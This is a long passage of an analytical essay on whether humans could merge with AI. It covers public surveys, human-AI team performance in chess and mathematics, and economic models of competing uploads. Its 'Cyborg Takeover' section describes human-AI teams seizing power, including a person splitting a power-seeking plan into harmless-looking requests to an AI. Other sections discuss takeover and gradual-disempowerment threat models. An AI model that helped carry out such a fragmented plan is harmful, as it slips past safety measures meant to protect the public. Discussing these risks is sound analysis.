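None of these surveys asked people whether they would use force to stop others from merging. Pew's respondents seemed to want something closer to ordinary regulation, since 83 per cent thought brain chips should meet a higher testing standard than medical devices. Some American states have banned employers from requiring staff to have microchips or other implants, which protects people who refuse without stopping anyone else.

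One of de Garis's readers argued that humans and artilects could live together, since humans evolved past the apes without wanting to exterminate them. De Garis replied that coexistence depended on trust, and pointed to how people treat cows and pigs. The apes aren't a reassuring example either, because every other great ape species is endangered, largely from hunting and deforestation. Merged people could endanger everyone else without hating them, so coexistence would require active protection.

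The Amish show that such protection is possible. They refuse many modern technologies but live peacefully beside people who use them, and in 1972 the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade. But a Terran's child who decided to merge at eighteen might never catch up with people who had started decades earlier, whereas an Amish teenager who leaves can catch up with the outside world in a few years.

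Unmerged people could not enforce a treaty against minds that could easily outwit them, so they would have to rely on merged people to police one another. This would be easiest to arrange early, while the two groups were still comparable and most merged people had unmerged parents and friends. Making merged people identify themselves would ease the fear of hidden ones, but a public register of them would be very useful to anyone planning a purge.

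De Garis would answer that Terran leaders have to plan for the worst because the survival of the species is at stake, but attacking is also dangerous. He gives Terrans "at least a 50-50 chance" of defeating the Cosmists in a war that he expects to kill billions, and he concedes in the same draft that the chance of artilects deciding to exterminate humanity "may be remote". By those estimates, a Terran who wanted humanity to survive would be foolish to attack. Frightened people don't always calculate so carefully, and a few of them could start the violence. De Garis expects assassinations of company bosses and arson at robot factories before any war. These are good reasons to take the danger seriously, but not to expect war simply because most people decline an implant.

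### People who can't afford to merge

Some people would be willing to merge but would fall behind because they couldn't afford it. In Pew's 2022 survey, 57 per cent expected brain chips to widen the gap between rich and poor, and only 10 per cent expected them to narrow it. MIT Technology Review's *Poll on Human Enhancement Shows Divided Public* (2016) describes a similar fear in Pew's earlier survey, that only the rich would benefit. According to UPI (2016), 63 per cent of respondents to that survey thought enhanced people would feel superior to everyone else. The Standard's *The future is cyborg* reported that most people in a later survey by the security company Kaspersky also expected only the rich to get such technology.

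These guesses about the future could matter politically even if they turn out to be wrong. People who can't afford to merge want something different from Terrans, who want nobody to merge, but both groups would resent the merged, and a movement against merging could recruit from both.

Lower prices would help those who wanted to merge. Mobile phones were once a luxury and are now common in poor countries, and a cheap old phone can still call an expensive new one. Governments could also pay for implants, as many already do for deaf people. But they would have to keep paying for upgrades, because at the rate of doubling assumed above, even the best implant available would fall behind the newest by a factor of 32 within ten years if it were never replaced.

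## Measurements of what people add when they work with AI

Upgrading a human-AI hybrid is worthwhile only while its biological brain still adds something. A pure AI could run on the same chips and software as the hybrid's artificial part, so the hybrid's only possible advantage is whatever the person contributes. If the person introduces mistakes, the pure AI is better. Nobody can test this with implants yet, but people have worked with computers on hard problems for decades, and researchers have measured how much the people help.

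### Centaur chess

The world chess champion Garry Kasparov lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. The next year he tried "advanced chess", in which each player could consult a computer during the game. He drew 3–3 with Veselin Topalov, whom he had beaten 4–0 without computers a month earlier. Kasparov calculated tactics better than Topalov, but this no longer helped him once both had a machine to do it.

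In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any combination of people and computers. Players called the mixed teams centaurs. Several grandmasters entered with their own computers, but two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won. They used three computers at once and were good at deciding what each should analyse and whose analysis to trust. Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, was no match for a strong player with an ordinary laptop. Eight years after Deep Blue's victory, people still added a good deal to such teams, and managing the machines well could matter more than playing chess well.

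This advantage didn't last. The best programs now have ratings roughly 700 points above the best human's. Human and program ratings aren't strictly comparable, but under the standard formula a gap that size gives the weaker player about 2 points per 100 games. When a player that much weaker disagrees with the program about a move, the player is almost always wrong. *Cyborg Periods*, an essay on the stages of AI progress, lists chess, Go and shogi as games where the human contribution has become "negligible to negative". It describes an earlier stage in which people and AI have different strengths and do best together, and suggests that this stage could be very brief in some fields and permanent in others.

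Chess may be a field where people become useless unusually early. It has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can improve by playing itself millions of times. It also seems to have a ceiling. Nearly every game is a draw in top-level correspondence chess, where players may use computers. A person can't improve on perfect play. Science and politics have no obvious ceiling.

### When a second opinion makes things worse

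*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, an AI did alone, and the two did together. On average, the teams did better than people alone but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

Hedges' *g* measures the size of each difference by dividing the gap between two average scores by the typical spread of scores, which puts accuracy, error rates and quality ratings on one scale. The teams scored +0.64 compared with people alone, but −0.23 compared with whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. If the better performer's scores followed a bell curve, the average team would be at about their 41st percentile.

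The merger position depends on how hybrids compare with AI alone, because a hybrid that easily outperformed ordinary people could still lose to a pure AI. Advocates of working with AI often cite comparisons with people working alone.

The results depended on the task. Compared with the better of the person or the AI working alone, teams scored −0.27 when choosing between fixed options, as in a diagnosis, and +0.19 when creating something, such as a text or an image. The gain on creative tasks could be due to chance, since it is based on only 34 results, but chance does not easily explain the difference between the two kinds of task. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work often combines an idea, which a person may supply, with routine filling-in, which an AI can do well.

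Relative ability mattered even more. Teams scored +0.46 when the person was better alone, but −0.54 when the AI was. One group of researchers used the same AI accuracy and the same kind of participants for two tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

People who knew their birds could apparently tell when to ignore the AI. People judging whether hotel reviews were fake did barely better than chance on their own, and they overruled the AI in the wrong cases. The AI was wrong about 27 per cent of the reviews, and accuracy fell by four percentage points when people could overrule it. Because a review is either fake or real, each overruling either corrected a mistake or introduced one. If people overruled the AI on 20 reviews in every 100, they corrected 8 mistakes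 and introduced 12.

People help with a task like this only if they are right in more than half the cases where they overrule the AI, and this gets harder as the AI improves. If an AI is 99 per cent accurate, someone who overruled it at random would be right once in a hundred times. To be right more than half the time, they would need to be extremely good at recognising its rare mistakes, which is unlikely if they are much less capable than the AI.

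### The same result with newer AI

Most of the systems in those experiments were not generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images. The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI alone in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). They used AI agents to find and read the studies, and the agents will keep adding new ones. By October 2026, the collection included 1,955 results from 420 papers.

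| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Teams compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Teams compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| 95% confidence interval for the second comparison | −0.39 to −0.07 | −0.52 to −0.18 |
| Number of results behind the second comparison | 370 | 171 |

The intervals overlap, so the teams may not have become worse relative to the better partner. But there is no sign that generative AI has solved the problem, and the two analyses share almost no studies. Fewer than one in ten of the newer results came with a measurement of the AI working alone, so most research on whether AI helps people can't show whether the people were needed.

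The newer figures have several weaknesses. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work. They included only peer-reviewed experiments, which take time to publish, so many of the models tested were probably well behind the best available in October 2026. Picking whichever partner scored higher also makes the comparison slightly harsh, because luck can put either one ahead. This effect is largest when the two are about equally good.

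Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, which is the most encouraging finding for advocates of merging. In the older experiments, the AI usually gave an answer and the person decided whether to accept it. An implant might divide work more finely than people do now, leaving the brain with whatever it does best. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the finding is only a correlation. Dividing the work also helps only as long as the person is better at some part of it.

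### Mathematicians and their machines

Mathematics in late 2026 provides more recent evidence, because mathematicians have been using the strongest models and often describe what they and the models each did. Their accounts aren't experiments, and they mostly describe successes. But proving something new is much harder than spotting a fake review, and software can check a proof, so there is less doubt about whether the result is correct.

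In some papers, people still supplied much of the thinking. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), a paper on finding the shortest routes through a network, acknowledges only that two OpenAI models assisted with some proofs and the writing. In *Quasi-abelian Cousin groups of number fields* (2026), the author supplied the main idea, the results and the proof strategy, and used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to develop and test arguments.

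Carlo Pagano's part in a result from Google DeepMind is harder to assess. In 1984 the mathematicians Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted how often certain patterns would occur in number systems where a number can break down into primes in more than one way. The new result proved their prediction that one average is exactly 2. According to Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture*, Pagano, who wrote his doctorate under Lenstra, steered the AI agents that found the proof. DeepMind also says the agents worked under his guidance, as reported in Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026).

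A Chinese news report, 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题* (2026), describes the order of events in more detail. The agents improved on a 26-year-old bound, then showed that the average was finite. The team urged them to look for the exact value, and they found it. Pagano came to understand the proof well enough to extract its central idea only after this. He turned the idea into a general method and gave it back to the agents, which used it to prove several further results. By this account, he did little of the original proof but made it much more useful, though another AI agent helped generalise it.

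The same system can also work without a mathematician. A week earlier, it had produced six papers in a day with no human involvement after the initial prompt, according to *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day* (Faisal, 2026). Nobody has measured how much better it does with someone like Pagano.

### Alpöge and the Riemann hypothesis

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, contributed more to the most famous of these results. In November he and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. By his own account, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge planned to combine two quite different ideas that worked together in a simplified problem, and he found the right setting for trying this on the real one. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish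 line".

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude* that the proof needed months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician and that current AI could not have found it alone. Alpöge's description supports the claim about guidance. It doesn't establish what Claude could have done alone, because nobody reports having given Claude the same problem and the same computing time without him.

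An earlier result suggests that very little guidance is sometimes enough. In August, Anthropic published a paper on the Riemann zeta function, which the hypothesis is about, with Claude as its author. According to the credits in Claude (2026), the argument was Claude's, and Jarred Sumner, a staff member, posed the problem and guided the investigation. Sumner is not a mathematician, and the AI company MindStudio reports that he mostly sent encouragement. He had asked for a proof of the hypothesis itself, and Anthropic describes the more modest result as an unintended by-product. Alpöge's expertise may explain why the later attempt succeeded, but Claude also had three more months of other people's discoveries to build on.

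A fair test would randomly assign a few hundred open problems to an AI working alone, the same AI with an expert, or the same AI with somebody like Sumner, with equal computing time for each. If the expert's group solved no more problems than the others, then experts would no longer be improving the AI's results in mathematics, as is already the case in chess.

### "Cyborg Takeover"

In December, Soundar and alkjash (2026) argued in *Cyborg Takeover*, an essay they label "paranoid speculation", that people closely integrated with AI will probably reach dangerous levels of ability before pure AI does. Part of their evidence is that Alpöge and Claude beat OpenAI to the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI has a professional mathematics team, and one website credits ChatGPT with about four times as many mathematical results as Claude, whereas Anthropic's effort seemed to consist of Alpöge working in his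 spare time. They infer that the partnership made the difference. That is plausible, but it is only one case, and Anthropic may have had the better model for this problem.

If an AI's ability rises by *r* points a year and a person adds *s* points to it, the team will reach any given level *s*/*r* years before the AI does alone. If *s* is 5 and *r* is 10, the lead is six months, and if progress doubles in speed, the lead falls to three months. If AI research stopped, AI alone would never reach a level above its current ability. Soundar and alkjash expect people to keep adopting AI and improving how they work with it, so teams still might reach that level.

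In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed in 2024, human-AI teams did worse on average than the AI alone when the AI was better than the person. In such cases *s* is negative, and the typical team would have no lead. Soundar and alkjash could reply that a takeover needs only one exceptional team. This is a good reply, but it helps the merger position less, because that position needs a large part of humanity to merge. If only people as gifted as Alpöge add anything to an AI, almost everyone who merged would contribute nothing.

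The essay also undermines the hope that merging would make powerful AI safe. Soundar and alkjash argue that safety measures designed for AI working alone are insufficient for teams of humans and AI. An AI trained never to seek power for itself might still help an ambitious person get it, and the person could divide the plan into requests that each looked harmless. A person can also hire staff, sign contracts and run for office, which makes a team more dangerous than its score on any test indicates.

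### Screens, goals and responsibility

All these teams communicated through screens and text, so none tested a direct neural link. People who misjudge an AI's advice about hotel reviews see only its conclusion, or at most a short explanation. With a good enough link, they might sense how confident the AI was, or notice a mistake while it was still working. This could reduce the losses from wrongly overruling it, though the brain's output would still be slow. Erler and Müller distinguish tools, which do a task for someone, from enhancements, which change how that person functions. A calculator gives its user the right answer without making them better at arithmetic. Most of today's partnerships with AI are closer to using a tool, but a true merger might be an enhancement.

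The experiments also leave out tasks that neither the person nor the AI could do alone, because Vaccaro and colleagues needed separate scores for each to make their comparison. The Riemann hypothesis may have been such a task in November 2026. If there are many other such tasks, the averages understate what people add.

Accuracy scores also leave out the choice of what to work on. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Claude disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an idea in algebra, in July. The mathematician Akhil Mathew had suggested the problem to Alpöge. His suggestion was very valuable, but a test of Claude's algebra would not measure its value. AI could also learn to choose problems, though. People's goals also make the work more likely to serve people, which is valuable even if it gives a hybrid no competitive advantage over an AI with its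 own goals.

People also take responsibility for results. For *Classification of torsion of elliptic curves over sextic fields* (2026), an OpenAI model produced almost all the mathematics in the first version of the proof, and Claude checked it and drafted the paper. The author then went through the paper line by line, rewrote most of it and took full responsibility for it. This work takes time, and the author, who already has AI-generated proofs of the next four cases, plans to publish the first three only after fully understanding and verifying them.

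Nobody could do the same for the Riemann proof at present. It is about 60,000 pages long (Landymore 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*), so reading it at ten pages a day would take more than sixteen years. Mathematicians accept it because a program has checked every step. Laws or professional rules could still require a human to approve work like this, which would keep people involved even if they added nothing to the answer. But anyone who ignored those rules could move on to the next problem before the people who followed them had finished reading.

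## Economic and evolutionary models of merged minds in competition

A person who slows an AI down loses little unless someone faster is competing for the same work or resources. How much this matters for the merger position depends on how fierce the competition would be and whether a merged mind could survive it without giving up whatever made it worth preserving. Nobody has data on economies of merged minds, so the evidence consists of models and thought experiments, whose conclusions depend heavily on assumptions about costs and ownership.

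### Moravec's market for computing space

In 1989 Moravec proposed that people could gain the advantages of machines without losing their identity. Moravec (1992), in *Pigs in Cyberspace*, explained why this might not last. He imagined a future in which computers fill most of the inhabited universe, and uploads live in them beside AIs at least as clever as people. Everyone sells their work to buy the memory and computing time they need to exist. Anyone who earns too little shrinks and disappears, or merges with someone else.

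Moravec assumed that an uploaded human mind would need a simulated body and surroundings to stay sane, because people in sensory deprivation tanks begin to hallucinate after about twelve hours. He estimated that the mind would take up less than 10¹⁵ bits, and the body and surroundings a thousand times more. This puts an upload at a disadvantage to an AI, which doesn't need a simulated body or surroundings. A chess program, for example, works directly on positions and moves, without a picture of the pieces. An upload has to translate everything into something familiar, so that other programs look like animals or demons and accounting entries look like gold coins. Moravec compared it to someone in a diving suit plodding along among acrobatic dolphins.

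To save money, the upload first gets rid of the simulated body, along with the parts of its mind that interpret the senses. Simpler programs now supply only the details it would have noticed, and the world still seems to contain colours, smells and faces. But the AIs are still more efficient, so the upload buys programs from them to replace some of its innermost thought processes. Each purchase makes it more like its suppliers. Eventually its thinking retains no trace of a body, and the resulting mind, Moravec concluded, "could in no sense be considered any longer human". (That verdict is open to dispute, since someone who judges by continuity might still count the upload as part of humanity.)

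Moravec's conclusion follows only if the upload has to earn its living and its human features cost more than they bring in. The conclusion also requires that parts of a mind can be exchanged for better ones and that nobody protects less efficient minds.

Human features may cost less than Moravec thought. A million uploads could share the same simulated streets and weather, so each would pay far less for them. Human features can also earn money, and Moravec allowed that a few uploads might make a living from "human-flavored art". But this income would last only while customers wanted such art and AIs couldn't imitate it, and the customers would face the same pressure to economise on their own tastes.

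It might also be hard to exchange parts of an uploaded mind. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) points out that engineers can design an AI to be easy to modify, whereas people may learn to copy brains before they understand them. An upload could still experiment on thousands of copies of itself and keep the changes that worked. If that failed, the upload would stay human but slow. Limits on modifying uploads therefore protect them only if their rivals face similar limits, and pure AIs might not.

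### The biological bottleneck

A hybrid can't discard its slowest part without ceasing to be a hybrid. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, shows how much that part costs. If a machine can do a fraction *f* of a job *n* times faster, and the rest of the job goes no faster than before, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*).

If 1 per cent of the work has to pass through the biological brain (*f* = 0.99), the hybrid is at most 100 times faster than the brain alone, even if the artificial part does everything else instantly.

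A project that would take an unaided person forty years, or about 80,000 working hours, would take about five minutes for an AI that thought a million times faster. A hybrid whose brain had to do 1 per cent of the work would need 800 hours, or about five months of full-time work. For the hybrid to take no more than twice as long as the AI, its brain could contribute only about five minutes of thought to the entire project. Chalmers expects that people who want to match the speed and capacity of nonbiological systems will probably have to give up their biological core entirely.

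The limit is less severe if the hybrid can take on larger projects. The computer scientist John Gustafson noted in 1988 that people with more processors tend to tackle bigger problems, while the part of the work they can't speed up stays about the same size. Someone who spent an hour choosing a goal could give the artificial part larger and larger projects, and the brain's share of the total work would fall. This might suit a hybrid studying the stars, if the person didn't mind leaving most of the decisions to the machine. It would help much less in a price war or a military conflict, where a rival could act thousands of times before the person finished a thought.

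### Losing share and dying out

Even a small handicap adds up. Sotala calculates that a mind running 10 per cent faster than another gains more than a month every year, and concludes that it would outcompete an otherwise equal mind. But being outcompeted can mean ceasing to exist or only becoming a smaller part of a growing world.

A simple model separates these outcomes. Suppose some uploads keep human traits that make them grow 10% more slowly than streamlined rivals. Both groups start out owning the same amount of computing power. Each time the rivals double ten times, the human-like uploads double only nine times, so their computing power relative to the rivals' halves. After the rivals have doubled *d* times, this ratio is 2^(−0.1*d*).

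| Doublings of the rivals | Size of human-like type | Size of rivals | Human-like share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 512 | 1,024 | 33% |
| 20 | 262,144 | 1,048,576 | 20% |
| 50 | 3.5 × 10¹³ | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 3% |
| 100 | 1.2 × 10²⁷ | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 0.1% |

By the last row, the human-like uploads have lost almost all their influence but are vastly richer than when they started. At 3 per cent growth a year, ten doublings take about 230 years. If the rivals doubled every three weeks, ten doublings would take seven months and a hundred would take less than six years.

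Growth like this can't last forever, and once every resource has an owner, one type can expand only at the other's expense. Suppose the two types split a million processors equally and nobody can build any more. If the ratio of human-like minds to the other type shrinks as before, the human-like type falls from 500,000 processors to about 333,000, then to 200,000, and eventually to fewer than a thousand. With the total fixed, a falling share means fewer minds, and the type dies out when it can no longer keep one running.

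Tenants would run out of money much sooner. If a streamlined mind earns $100 a day from a processor and can copy itself freely, its copies will bid the rent up to about $100. A human-like tenant who earns $90 would then lose $10 a day and use up savings of $1,000 in 100 days. A human-like upload that owned its processor could live there indefinitely, although it would make more money by renting the processor to a streamlined mind. But the owner would also need protection from theft, and a tax of $95 a day would be enough to force it out, since it earns only $90.

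### Hanson's economy of copies

In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson described how wages could fall to the cost of staying alive even without pure AI. He assumed that people would learn to copy brains before they could design human-level AI, which now looks unlikely. His argument still matters to the merger position because every worker in his economy is or used to be a person, and competition transforms the population anyway.

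His example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer and might agree to be copied if she thought the copy would find its life worth living. The copy needs no childhood or training, and it can borrow money for its computer and repay it from its wages. If even a few good lawyers accept such terms, they will keep copying themselves until wages fall to the lowest that any of them will accept. Most other lawyers will lose their jobs, and a large fraction of those still working could be copies of the same lawyer.

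This process selects for values as well as skills. People who thought life worth living even when it was hard or short would leave the most copies, and investors would seek them out as the borrowers most likely to repay. Hanson expects uploads to give up whatever fails to raise their productivity in the long run. They could stop having children, for example, because a trained adult copy would be much cheaper. Many would also come to see deleting a recent copy as no worse than forgetting a party after drinking too much. But Hanson doesn't expect uploads to become as poor as possible, since lineages that copied themselves recklessly would run out of money.

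In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects brain emulations, or "ems", to displace humans from most jobs. An employer could train one em and copy it a million times, and the world economy might double every few weeks.

Hanson's ems remain recognisably human because nobody understands the brain well enough to redesign it. This prevents the stripping-down that Moravec described, but competition can still reduce humanity's variety by filling the world with a few exceptionally hard-working personalities. Hanson thinks many of his predictions would no longer hold once someone built human-level AI at a competitive price or learned to modify brains substantially.

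Hanson is more hopeful about people who own assets. They could hold shares in firms that lend to uploads, and grow richer while their wages collapsed. Their descendants would form "a rich but marginalized lineage", much like the human-like uploads in the table. But people would have to acquire assets before wages fell, and many have little to sell except their labour. He suggests that they could exchange part of their future wages for shares, or that governments could tax uploads and compensate the losers.

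The owners would also need the uploads to keep paying them. Hanson points out that short people don't rise up and kill tall people, partly because the two groups live together and are often friends. He therefore recommends letting uploads live, work and trade among everyone else. This is sensible advice, but short and tall people have similar abilities and depend on one another. Uploads running hundreds of times faster than their creditors might question whether they got anything in return for paying.

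### Copies that agree to die

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman thinks that groups whose members are willing to die for the group might outcompete others. He imagines saving an upload's state when it is rested and at its most productive. For each short task, the group would run a fresh copy from that state and delete it afterwards, which might multiply productivity severalfold. The group could also try different kinds of training on thousands of copies, keep the best copies and delete the rest.

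An upload that wanted to go on living couldn't work like this. If competition had pushed wages down to subsistence, even a small disadvantage could leave it unable to pay for the computer it runs on. Shulman notes that people who share Parfit's view of survival might accept deletion more readily, because other copies would carry on their plans.

The same willingness would help in war. Shulman describes two powers, each able to destroy the other by striking first, though the attacker would lose 90 per cent of its population to retaliation. Ordinary people would regard that loss as a catastrophe, but a superorganism could replace its dead from saved copies as soon as it had built new hardware, so it might attack.

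Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that property, contracts and trade could achieve most of these gains with fewer resources. Before being copied, an upload could agree that the copy's life would end when the copy could no longer pay for it. Hanson compares this to farmers, who long faced starvation if their land produced too little. He also thinks that shared values take a lot of resources to maintain. Teams and firms maintain them better than nations do, and a group that kept returning to one saved copy would lose much of what its other copies had learned.

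These are good reasons to doubt that a single superorganism would take over the world, but they offer little reassurance to someone hoping to live forever as an upload, because a copy that stops being useful dies under Hanson's contracts, just as it does in Shulman's superorganism.

### Owners without influence

Owning capital might not protect people for long if they had lost their other sources of power. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how this could happen without any AI attacking anyone. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well largely because those systems need people. Workers receive about 60 per cent of US national income, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending. If AI did the work, a government could live on taxes from AI companies, much as some states live on oil, and would have less reason to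 listen to its citizens. Companies and countries that kept people in charge would fall behind those that didn't.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative disempowerment*, in which people stay comfortable but control a shrinking part of the economy, from *absolute disempowerment*, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. The human-like owners in the table are relatively disempowered, while the evicted tenant is absolutely disempowered. Relative disempowerment could become absolute, because people who had lost their influence might be unable to defend the laws that protected their property. AI companies could also outbid them for land and energy.

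The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that capital is poor protection during rapid technological change. England's landed aristocrats began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. Still, many aristocratic families stayed rich for generations, so the example is better evidence of losing relative power than of dying out.

The number of people capital could protect depends on how wealth translates into control of AI. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models households that save because they expect AI to replace all human labour, with richer households then controlling more of the AI labour. If control is proportional to wealth, people with small savings keep a small stake. If control rose with the square of wealth, someone with half as much money as their neighbour would control only a quarter as much AI labour,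 and an even steeper relationship could leave the richest in control of nearly all of it.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment share the assumption that AI will keep improving without interruption. A long pause would give people more time to secure their position. So far, though, progress has been rapid enough to make the assumption reasonable.

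Merging could help with this problem, because governments would have a reason to look after merged people who did work the economy needed. That depends on the human part adding something to the work, and in current human-AI teams it often doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues suggest instead developing AI delegates that represent people's interests faithfully and can keep pace with the competition. Such delegates would give people some of the influence they hoped to gain from merging, without altering their brains.

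### Letting AI do the competing

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith took up this possibility in a July 2025 talk on whether goodness can compete. He thinks biological human labour will clearly be uncompetitive eventually, but he doesn't think it follows that human values will be. When parents hire a guard for their children, the guard's labour serves the parents' values. People might similarly own AIs that did all the competing, and spend the proceeds on living as they liked. An upload in this position could keep its simulated body, since it wouldn't have to work for a living.

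In the two-type model, human traits reduce a population's growth rate by a tenth however large it becomes, because every worker has them. An owner with one human-like mind and a growing workforce of AIs might instead pay a fixed amount to stay human. Suppose that this amount is a tenth of the owner's income at the start, and that the owner reinvests everything else at the same rate of return as a rival who spends nothing. As the owner's fortune grows, the expense becomes a trivial share of income. The owner's wealth settles at about nine-tenths of the rival's, whereas in the two-type model the ratio would keep halving.

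To live this way, the owner would need secure property and AIs that reliably did what they were told. Merging was supposed to avoid the problem of building such AIs. The owner wouldn't strictly need to upload, but uploading might still be worthwhile because, as Carlsmith notes, an enemy could exploit the frailty of biological bodies. An upload could keep backups and wouldn't need breathable air.

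Carlsmith's hardest case is a rival that wants only to grow, which he calls a "locust". If a locust would burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster, someone who wanted the galaxy for music and friendship couldn't copy its strategy without destroying what they were fighting for. The case contradicts what is known as the strategy-stealing assumption, which some people make, that anyone with good values can copy any strategy a ruthless competitor uses and spend the winnings differently.

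How dangerous locusts would be depends partly on whether it is easier to attack or defend in space. If defence is much easier, slower civilisations could keep what they already hold. Carlsmith has met many people who are confident that defence is much easier, but he doesn't share their certainty.

### Which human traits would survive

In Shulman's summary, Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes how unrestrained competition among emulations could largely remove happiness, conscious experience and humour from the future. Sotala cites the same paper for the possibility that a whole population might rely on a few shared modules for nearly all its skills and learn very little for itself. Buying a better module for arithmetic seems harmless, but someone who also bought modules for conversation and judgement might have little of their own mind left.

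Sotala offers a biological parallel in *Technology will destroy human nature*. In the 1960s the biologist Sol Spiegelman put RNA from a virus into a test tube with plenty of raw material and the enzyme that copies it. The RNA no longer had to infect anything, so shorter strands, which copied faster, took over. After 74 rounds the RNA had shrunk from about 4,500 nucleotides to 218. Sotala fears that as technology removes the constraints people live under, those who discard their unnecessary traits will outcompete those who keep them.

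But a test tube is an unusually easy place to live, and the shrunken RNA, known as "Spiegelman's monster", could not have survived outside it. Harsher environments have produced much richer creatures. Millidge argues in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026) that human values are a product of Malthusian competition, the struggle for limited resources that drove the evolution of complex life. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), Moravec gave a reason to expect some of these values to last. The superintelligences he describes living in space can remember their dealings with billions of others, so a reputation for decency is very valuable.

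This reply is fair for honesty and cooperation, and perhaps for curiosity. It is less convincing for traits that solved problems uploads wouldn't have. Parents love their children partly because babies need years of care, and a copied adult needs none. Consciousness might survive if every sufficiently intelligent, self-reflective mind has it. Carlsmith thinks this is possible, but nobody knows whether it is true.

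### Agreeing on limits

If everyone would prefer to keep their human traits and gives them up only because others do, they could all gain from an agreement to stop, much like an arms-control treaty. But rivals who are happy with what competition has made of them wouldn't join, and Carlsmith thinks that the best futures would require considerable control, at least over locusts. Bostrom argued in his 2004 paper that, under some conditions, only a globally coordinated policy could prevent evolution from eliminating what people care about.

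A country would find it hard to ban ruthless copying alone. If economies could double within weeks, a country that allowed it could soon dominate those that did not. Shulman suggests that superorganisms could help enforce a treaty. Each power would contribute copies of a trusted upload to joint inspection teams. The teams would send only short, public messages so that they could not leak secrets, and would regularly return to their saved states so that their loyalties could not change. A larger version of this system could become a *singleton*, a single authority able to control evolution across the world. It would have to exist before colonists scattered through space. Shulman also warns that the same methods could make a dictatorship permanent.

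In 1994, Moravec proposed reserving the Earth for people. Robot companies would pay taxes to support them, and laws built into the companies' software would keep the companies obedient. People could improve their health and intelligence within broad human limits. Anyone who wanted to go further would have to give up their vote, their income and the right to live on Earth, in return for enough money to settle in space. There these former humans, or "Exes", would compete with machines that had outlived their parent companies. An Ex that failed to keep up would probably be "eaten", meaning that others would take its materials and useful thoughts for their own use.

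Under this arrangement, the people who declined to merge would be safest. People who merged would face full competition, and Moravec thought that those who waited too long to leave might routinely be eaten. His plan also requires the Exes to leave the Earth alone, or the obedient companies to be strong enough to defend it.

Protection might have to continue indefinitely. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models populations of humans and AIs that affect each other's growth. AI systems that share software and hardware can all fail together, and people can choose which ones to restore. If people restore the ones that have helped them, helping people works like insurance, and natural selection can favour it even though it slows the AIs' growth in normal times.

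This works only if people can identify the helpful systems and the AIs can't easily recover by themselves. But AIs might learn to repair themselves, and people might stop checking which systems were helpful, since checking takes effort and everyone shares the benefit. Lo and Zhao also find that selection can favour some help for humans but too little to stop their numbers falling. In the model, humans don't die out as long as the AIs depend on them for repairs, because a decline in the human population weakens the AIs too. Humans would lose this protection if AIs no longer needed them.

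The model does not include merged minds, but merged people who no longer needed anyone else would be in much the same position as self-repairing AIs.

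## Strategic arguments over whether merging can come before superhuman AI

People can compete with pure AI as merged minds, or agree with it on limits, only if they merge before pure AI takes the decision away from them. In the early 1990s, it was reasonable to expect that they would merge in time.

### Vinge's easier road

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularised the idea of a technological singularity, the point at which minds more intelligent than any human take over progress and make the future impossible to predict. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He thought most people overlooked one route to it, which he called intelligence amplification: improving people with networks, better interfaces and eventually direct links to the brain. He thought this was very likely a "much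 easier road" than pure AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in humans, and building on a person ought to be easier than working out what a person is and then making a machine that is all of that.

His more modest proposals included entering teams of people and computers in chess tournaments, five years before Kasparov tried it. He thought a brain link carrying 100 bits a second would greatly help stroke patients. A much faster connection to an adult brain seemed almost intractable to him, so he proposed experiments on animal embryos, whose brains could grow around the hardware.

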